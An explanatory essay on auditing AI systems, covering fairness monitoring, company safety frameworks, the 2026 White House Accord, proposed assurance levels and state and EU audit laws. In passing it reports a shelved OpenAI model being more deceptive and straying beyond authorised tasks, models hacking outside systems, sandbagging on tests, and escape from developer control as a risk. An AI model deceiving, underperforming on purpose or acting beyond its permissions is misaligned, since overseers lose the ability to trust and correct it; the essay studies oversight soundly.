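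Automated monitoring is inexpensive, but a badly designed monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose 40 men and 40 women apply to the retailer each month, and their true selection rates stay at 25% and 22% respectively. The monthly ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance in about two months out of five. If every alarm required a full audit, the retailer would soon ignore them. It could instead combine several months of data and treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely.

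An auditor can check whether an update made matters worse by running the old and new versions on the same applications. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated such comparisons, measuring gaps in error rates between groups. They found that the method used to calculate the margin of error could affect how trustworthy that margin was, and that a method that gave more clear-cut verdicts was not necessarily more reliable. The comparison also requires a working copy of the old version, so a developer that rents its language model has to run the test before the provider withdraws that model.

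In principle, some updates could leave a fairness finding intact. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) analyzes mathematically which updates preserve an audited property, such as equal selection rates for two groups, but it covers traditional predictive models and leaves language models for later work. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it counts, while AI auditors have no consensus on how much a system must change before it needs certifying again. Such a threshold would need to be strict enough to require an audit when the retailer switches to a new language model, but not so strict that the retailer is constantly paying for new audits.

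### Whether all this becomes paperwork

One objection is that companies will learn to produce the documents without changing their products. The hiring developer could fill in every form, write a thoughtful impact assessment, and still sell a program with a ratio of 0.60. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* calls this risk performative compliance and suggests that publishing the reports regularly would put a company's reputation at stake. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

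Raji and colleagues partly agree with this criticism. They call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider the slowness useful when companies are rushing systems into sensitive areas. They also advise against checklists of yes-or-no questions, which are easy to tick through. Asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk works better, because someone who did no assessment will find that harder to answer. The documents also help the auditor, who in the hiring example found the points for warehouse experience only because someone had recorded what the program rewarded.

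Mökander and colleagues reply that auditing's limits are no reason to avoid using it alongside other safeguards. They think auditors can at least make a company's choices and trade-offs explicit, so that others can dispute them. This is a fair defence of audits in general, but it would also justify an audit that was of little use.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which an audit succeeds if developers use the findings to produce a model that then passes. The hiring audit meets this standard because the ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.88. Completed forms alone would not meet it. The standard still depends on a good test, since a developer can improve the ratio and neglect everything else. Testing on fresh applications and checking job performance make that harder.

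The ICO's audits give both sides some support. Of the 296 recommendations, the largest group concerned companies' frameworks for managing privacy, closely followed by impact assessments and risk management. A sceptic could fairly call much of that paperwork, but the auditors also looked at how the products worked. BCLP's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), another law firm's summary, reports that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and that some let recruiters filter out people with legally protected characteristics. Fixing these faults would directly affect who gets considered for a job. ICO (2024) reports that the companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation, but an auditor would have to go back to check whether they removed the filters.

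## The case for company controls and shared industry practice

The developer in the hiring example could have found the points for warehouse experience before release without an outside auditor. Its engineers had built the program, and a competent colleague could have seen from the company's records what the program rewarded. People who favour company controls think many faults can be found this way. They want each company to run internal controls, which are procedures to prevent, detect or correct failures. They also want the industry to turn the best of these procedures into shared standards, with outside auditors in a supporting role.

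### Why developers might be the best checkers

A developer knows things about a model that an outsider might take months to learn, such as what data went into it and which tests the staff didn't have time to run. The developer is also usually the first to see a problem, because it runs the model long before anyone else. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

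A developer can also stop a training run or withdraw a model within hours, and it can change its tests between one model and the next. A regulator normally needs legal authority and evidence before it can act, and new laws take longer still. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) supports the bill but calls that "a very, very long wait".

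Knowledge of an ordinary decision system is usually split between companies, as it was between the hiring program's developer and the retailer, so no single company knows the whole system best.

Few people in the industry now argue that companies should check themselves without outside help. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three support independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagree about the government's role. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from the three companies have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who controls the outside checks and how much influence those checks have.

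### How practice becomes a standard

Frontier developers began by writing rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These safety frameworks work in much the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the company has to add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before continuing.

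Legislators later took up the idea. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This history is good evidence for the companies' position, because legislators had working examples to build on.

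But a company can weaken its own rules as quickly as it can strengthen them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Two broader standards apply to ordinary systems as well as frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. In the hiring example, the retailer would govern by naming someone responsible for the cutoff, and map by recording whom the program could harm. It would measure by calculating each group's selection rate, and manage by deciding whether to fix the program, restrict it or stop using it. Some laws reward companies for following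 the framework. Texas, for example, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's framework or a similar one.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires written policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior managers. Unlike NIST's framework, it is designed for certification by outside bodies. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

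The certificate covers the management system, not the product. Neither standard sets a minimum selection ratio, so a certified vendor could in principle sell the hiring program that failed its first test. This generality helps the standards last. ISO/IEC 42001 is older than the first reasoning models and still applies to the companies that make them, but it leaves the choice of tests and thresholds largely to those companies.

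### When outside assessors come in

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outsiders to check their work. The report does not cover auditing in general, but many of the assessments it describes would supply evidence for an audit.

| Purpose | What the outsider does | Example | Main limit |
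|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | Rerunning the tests on a model that fell just below a danger threshold | The outsider works within the developer's own approach |
| Robustness | Tests the model with different methods, including attacks on its safeguards | Trying techniques that a criminal might use | Assessors work in different ways, so their results are hard to compare |
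| Supplementation | Provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks | Designing a test in a specialised or classified field | The outsider is mainly helping the developer, not judging its claims |

Confirmation can be demanding. A reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles, or whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge. Someone who reruns a test may find that small changes in wording alter the result. Reading the method would not reveal this fault, which is why the Forum treats reviewing and rerunning as separate jobs.

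The Forum holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go. The Forum thinks limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or over a threshold may also need outside assessors who use their own methods.

That is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far a model is from the threshold. If those tests underestimate the model, the company will call in few outside experts when it needs them most. Companies could reduce this risk by submitting some apparently safe models, chosen at random, to a full outside assessment.

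### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt to turn company practice into a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

The accord came together quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

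The accord's four layers resemble the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains and many large companies use to control risk. In that model, the managers who make a product are responsible for its risks, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. The internal auditors are independent of management and answer to the board. Outside auditors are not one of the three lines.

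The table's description of each layer comes from *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed the dates in December with the administration's AI task force.

| Layer of the accord | Its job | Nearest equivalent in the three lines model | Date |
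|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Managers, with risk specialists | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | Risk specialists or internal auditors | Form by 31 December 2026 |
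| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Outside auditors | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that problems are fixed | The board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The internal team's role is unclear. Mascellino describes it as checking controls that other people run, which is an internal auditor's job, but in the December commitments it monitors model safety, which sounds more like the work of risk specialists. A team that runs the monitoring can't audit it independently. Jonas Schuett, who applied the three lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), argues that the model can help them find gaps in their coverage of risk. In this case, the gap would be the lack of an internal auditor at a company that already has many people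 monitoring risk.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines. The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for completing the audits. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the deadlines, says that no one has fully defined the "key areas" the internal controls must cover.

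The accord also does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. One possible remedy is accreditation, the formal recognition that an auditor is competent and impartial.

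Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the approach altogether, saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the same article, companies were already taking some of the steps promised in the accord, or had promised them before.

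Supporters reply that the accord is a beginning. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

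Public dates also put some pressure on companies, since journalists can now ask each one whether it has hired an auditor. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The federal government also has a framework for testing models, separate from the accord.

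Another defence is that detailed rules would be premature. The Frontier Model Forum points out that technical standards for testing frontier models don't yet exist, and a bad test fixed in an agreement could be worse than none. This is a reasonable excuse for omitting test methods but not for omitting auditor independence, since the signatories could have agreed without new research that an auditor should not judge controls it helped to design.

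### Boeing's 737 MAX

Critics of self-certification often cite the two 737 MAX crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, although they are supposed to represent the FAA in this role.

The MAX had control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pitched up too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one false reading could set it off. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure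 found that several of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the simulator test, but none told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing therefore had the inside knowledge that the case for company controls depends on. Its staff saw the problem six years before the first crash and could have acted at once. But the outside body that could have intervened did not know what they knew, and Boeing was competing with Airbus to deliver a new aircraft, much as AI developers compete with one another.

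Defenders of company controls have two good replies. First, Boeing lacked some of what the accord promises. Its board had no committee devoted to aircraft safety until after the crashes, and an outside auditor free to read test records might have found the simulator result. Second, Congress kept the delegation system. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for pressuring them. Congress evidently thought the employees' expertise was worth keeping if someone protected their independence.

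Both replies support internal checks with outside backing, which is a weaker position than support for self-policing. Even the flawed American system had a regulator that could ground the 737 MAX, as the FAA did in March 2019, but the accord gives nobody comparable power over an AI model.

### Two cases at OpenAI

On 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not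 training a model".

This is the best recent example of a company's controls working as their supporters say they should. OpenAI's staff found the fault before customers had the model, and the company gave up a flagship release in a very competitive market without a court or new law requiring it to.

It is harder to say why the controls worked. OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure at the time. Its models had recently hacked outside systems, and Basu cites a New York Times report, published the day after the shelving, that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. If that report is right, the company listened to its staff this time after ignoring them before. OpenAI also chose the standard and ran the tests. When it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, an outside auditor with both sets of results could have established whether the faults were gone or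 the tests had become easier.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

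The public evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and outside testing would be difficult if employees ignored the rules for sharing it. But a company could also use such rules to punish people for telling an assessor something embarrassing. Either way, internal controls may suffer similar damage, because colleagues who can't tell which happened may share less with outsiders. That would also weaken external audits, since auditors rely on employees to explain what is missing from the records.

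OpenAI's account would have been easier to believe if someone outside management had reviewed the dismissals. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the board has a say in removing the head of internal audit, which makes it harder for executives to get rid of one whose findings they dislike. The same reasoning applies to anyone whose job includes giving outside assessors bad news, even if, like the researchers, they are not internal auditors. The accord's independent board committees could review such dismissals if the companies give them the power.

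## The case for private auditors under public supervision

An independent board committee can review a dismissal or a shelved model, but it is still part of the company it oversees. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside private auditors, both commercial firms and nonprofits, examine the leading AI companies. A government-backed body would set rules for the auditors, inspect their work and bar those who did it badly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) already does this for American financial auditors.

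The plan covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, mainly those that keep their models' weights secret. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

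The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Some of these organisations would probably gain business if audits became normal, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's optimism. However, many of its recommendations would make auditors' work harder.

### Why not leave it to government

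The main reason to use private auditors is expertise. Auditing frontier models requires people who could otherwise work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of these people, or change their methods as quickly as the models change. They also worry that governments would have too much power if they ran the audits as well as regulating AI companies, enforcing the law against them and making national security policy.

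The argument about expertise is weaker than it looks because it is partly about pay. The PCAOB, a nonprofit outside the civil service, can pay more than a government agency. A public inspectorate with the same freedom to set salaries could compete for the same experts.

The argument about power is harder to answer. Private auditors would use different methods and make different mistakes, whereas a single inspectorate that tended to miss a certain kind of problem would miss it at every company. But a company can't shop around for a more lenient government inspector.

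Brundage and colleagues want governments to oversee private auditors by defining how independent and competent they must be and punishing those whose work is negligent or misleading. Without that oversight, they expect audits to decline into what they call "compliance theater".

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit can't justify as much confidence as a three-year one, but a press release could call both independent audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

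| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box, plus internal records and staff interviews | The parts nobody sampled are like the parts the auditor did sample, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
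| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models, with authority to examine any process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

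An auditor with black-box access can only query a model, while one with white-box access can also inspect its weights and internal workings. Grey-box access falls in between, and might let the auditor remove every safeguard and see some of the internal workings.

In a hypothetical example, a company says that its new model can't substantially help someone make a biological weapon and that it has trained no other model that can.

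At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, and read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. They run their own biology tests and ask senior staff who approves a release. If the model readily gives dangerous instructions, they will probably find out. They may miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and they must rely on what the company tells them about its other models. A clean result therefore covers one system for a short time. Brundage and colleagues concede that some industries wouldn't call work this limited an audit. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

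At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own biology tests to see whether it reported them fairly. They look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They also compare the statistical signatures of the model they tested and the model customers use to check that they match. They use release records and interviews across several departments to check whether staff followed the official procedure. This audit should expose a company that skipped tests or reported only the flattering ones, but it could easily miss a second model that nobody mentioned.

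At **AAL-3**, the auditor looks for that second model. One method is compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its chips. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and it can account for 69 million of them. If a dangerous model takes 20 million chip-hours to train, the missing 3 million are too few to train one. But seven months of similar gaps would be enough, so the auditor has to keep watching. The lead auditor stays for years and can read internal messages about safety, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. These measures should expose most concealment, but a company could still avoid detection by tampering with the monitoring equipment or conspiring with a supplier.

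At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams examine chips for tampering, inspect sites at short notice and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. These checks should rule out even fairly small secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control because they think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. Governments would probably have to take part, partly because some of the evidence would be secret.

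When the paper appeared, auditors had done only a few early audits at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors found better ways to protect trade secrets and agreed on standard methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art.

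Both recommended levels work only if the company isn't actively deceiving its auditor. This is a problem because distrust of the companies is a large part of the case for outside audits. Still, much harm comes from carelessness, and a team that skips a test to meet a deadline may leave an obvious gap in its records.

The levels also show readers what an audit did not attempt. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud and auditors think they promised something more modest. Marking a report AAL-1 would at least make the audit's limits explicit.

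The obvious way for a company to resist an audit is to deny the auditors access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company does this without a good reason. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they can't get the evidence they need.

### Auditing the auditors

In most places anyone can offer to audit an AI system. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and extra endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. A firm would earn accreditation through its qualified staff and its quality controls. People without the qualification could still do technical work under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit academics this way, since many have the skills and would benefit from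 the extra income.

A supervisor modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would then monitor the accredited firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its standards. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. An equivalent for AI would set baseline standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

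The supervisor could itself fall under the influence of AI companies, audit firms or one government. Brundage and colleagues suggest varied funding, a board with many members from outside both industries, and seats that several governments can fill or vacate. These measures would make the supervisor harder to capture but probably also slower, which is a drawback because speed is one of the main reasons for preferring private auditors.

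Its standards would be difficult to write. Companies would optimise for the tests if the standards were too detailed, and such standards would soon be out of date, while standards that were too loose would let companies look for the auditor who read them most generously. The paper proposes fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change, much as the PCAOB does with its general principles. This seems right for test methods, but, as with the White House accord, it does not justify being vague about independence.

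The small number of frontier developers makes it hard for auditors to stay financially independent of them. In other fields, people start to question an auditor's independence when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm whose only work was auditing six frontier developers for equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, exceeding both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could also take clients other than frontier developers. They want strict limits on selling consultancy alongside audits, since an auditor with a consulting contract has more to lose by reporting bad news.

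Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies also own shares in them. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit. The paper also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for audits.

This could take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want donors, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund watchdogs that publish ratings of audits. It would be useful to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If they often disagree, accrediting them would be premature, because an audit's conclusions would depend too much on who carried it out.

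### Demand from insurers and buyers

Companies might pay for audits even if no law required them, provided their customers insisted. Few hospitals, for example, could test a frontier model properly themselves, but one good audit could serve thousands of buyers. Audits would also help careful developers compete. A careless company can now make the same safety claims as a careful one at much lower cost, and buyers have trouble telling the two companies apart.

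Insurers could add to the pressure on developers to get audited. They have little past data on harm from AI, and some have begun to exclude it from their policies. An insurer that trusted an audit could offer better terms to businesses that build on the audited model, which would give them a financial reason to choose it. This requires policies that state clearly whether they cover AI, because a business that assumes its general policy does won't look for better cover. Insurers often need government approval to exclude a risk, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly, whether or not they approve them.

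An insurer can price the risk of a chatbot giving customers wrong refunds once it has seen enough of these errors. But according to the paper, insurance probably can't do as much about the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

Governments, which are also large buyers, could require an audit at a stated level, from an accredited auditor, before buying AI for health services or defence. This would create business for auditors without imposing a rule on the whole industry. But neither insurers nor buyers have much influence over a company with little to sell. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. A government would probably have to make audits compulsory to reach companies like that, or companies that see an advantage in cutting corners.

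### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors in January, as a low-tech way to reach the higher assurance levels. An auditor with at least as much access as an employee can see changes as they happen instead of reconstructing them from records a year later.

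They would also hear things that nobody writes down. An employee who thinks a test was rushed could mention it to a colleague down the corridor. That takes less courage than contacting an outside organisation, which could matter a good deal after the dismissals at OpenAI.

The paper points to nuclear power plants and the largest banks in the United States, where embedded inspectors are routine. These are useful precedents for giving auditors that kind of access, but less useful for private auditing, because the inspectors in both industries work for a public supervisor, so a nuclear plant's owner, for example, can't replace an inspector with one from a rival firm.

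One objection to embedding is capture. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the company sees them, or hope for a job there. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed said that capture had set in within three weeks. Rotating evaluators helps, and the US nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. It also helps if evaluators' pay and promotion depend entirely on an employer outside the company.

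Redaction is the other difficulty. An evaluator who sees everything will see details that nobody should publish, such as how to bypass a safeguard against biological weapons. But a company with the power to remove those details could also remove embarrassing ones, and the public might then learn only that an evaluator had been given access.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. These rules would work for embedded evaluators too. The most important limit on the company is probably that it may withhold evidence for a good reason, but may not withhold or soften the evaluator's conclusion.

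### What the laws require

Several governments have adopted parts of this model, but none has adopted all of it. In the table, a notified body is an outside organisation that an EU country has approved to check products.

| Law | Who is audited | By whom | Against what | How often | What must be published | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party | The company's own safety framework | Every year | At least the framework and a report before each new model | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Most duties 1 January 2027; audits 1 January 2028 |
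| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | A verification organisation that the state has designated | Measures and methods the organisation submits to the state | No set interval | The state's criteria for designation | The organisation can lose its designation | In force 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No company by order; the law regulates auditors | Registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | No set interval | Auditors' registration details | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
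| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Nobody; a state commission studies the idea | None | None | None by companies | None | 1 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of some biometric systems, and of AI in regulated products such as many medical devices | A notified body | The Act's requirements | Before sale, after substantial changes, and at intervals | An entry in an EU database for most of the biometric systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
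| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it and make the most capable general-purpose models | Independent outside evaluators | Severe, large-scale risks from the model | As part of assessing each model, with exceptions | Summaries, where they help others judge or reduce the risk | The same maximum fine, for breaching the Act's underlying duties | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

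### Illinois orders audits

Illinois was the first state to require frontier AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but neither required such an audit. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says it "was quietly stripped" after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

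The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model materially contributes to mass casualties by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. According to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the company's own use of its models.

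But the company still writes the promises, and an auditor will find it hard to fail a company for breaking a vague one. The law could therefore tempt companies to write vaguer frameworks. A supervisor that set minimum standards would reduce that temptation.

The fines are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about the same amount, so a company that considered only the first fine would save little or nothing by complying. The audit's small share of revenue also weakens the complaint that audits are too expensive, at least for companies of this size.

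Illinois delayed the audits until 2028, but that leaves little time to create a profession. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says auditors have roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise and infrastructure.

### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal with auditors and leave companies free not to hire them. (SB 53, its 2025 law on safety frameworks, is separate.)

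SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to choose them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons including misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Companies may pay the IVOs that assess them, but the fee can't depend on the result.

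This is close to the accreditation that Brundage and colleagues want. The law also lets IVOs redact trade secrets and details that threaten security in their annual reports to the state. Any published version must describe what kind of material is missing and why, as far as that is safe, and the IVO must keep the removed information for five years.

The legislature dropped some stronger ideas before passing the law. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version in which a state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill once gave developers of certified systems some protection in court. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

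AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs under state law must register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to state which standards they use and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, but it does not require them to pass an examination. Registration identifies an auditor to customers, but it is much weaker evidence of the auditor's competence.

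The rules on independence are more specific. An auditor may not judge a system that it helped to design or run, or assign anyone who worked for the auditee on the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not, so an auditor could write a lenient report and start work for the auditee within days. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

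Each audit report must list the faults found, any suitable remedies, and what the auditor couldn't examine. The auditor gives the report to the auditee, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, and the law protects employees who do. The agency may investigate and remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Unlike the PCAOB, however, the agency has no duty to inspect audits routinely, so it might never learn of a bad audit that pleased the client unless an employee spoke up.

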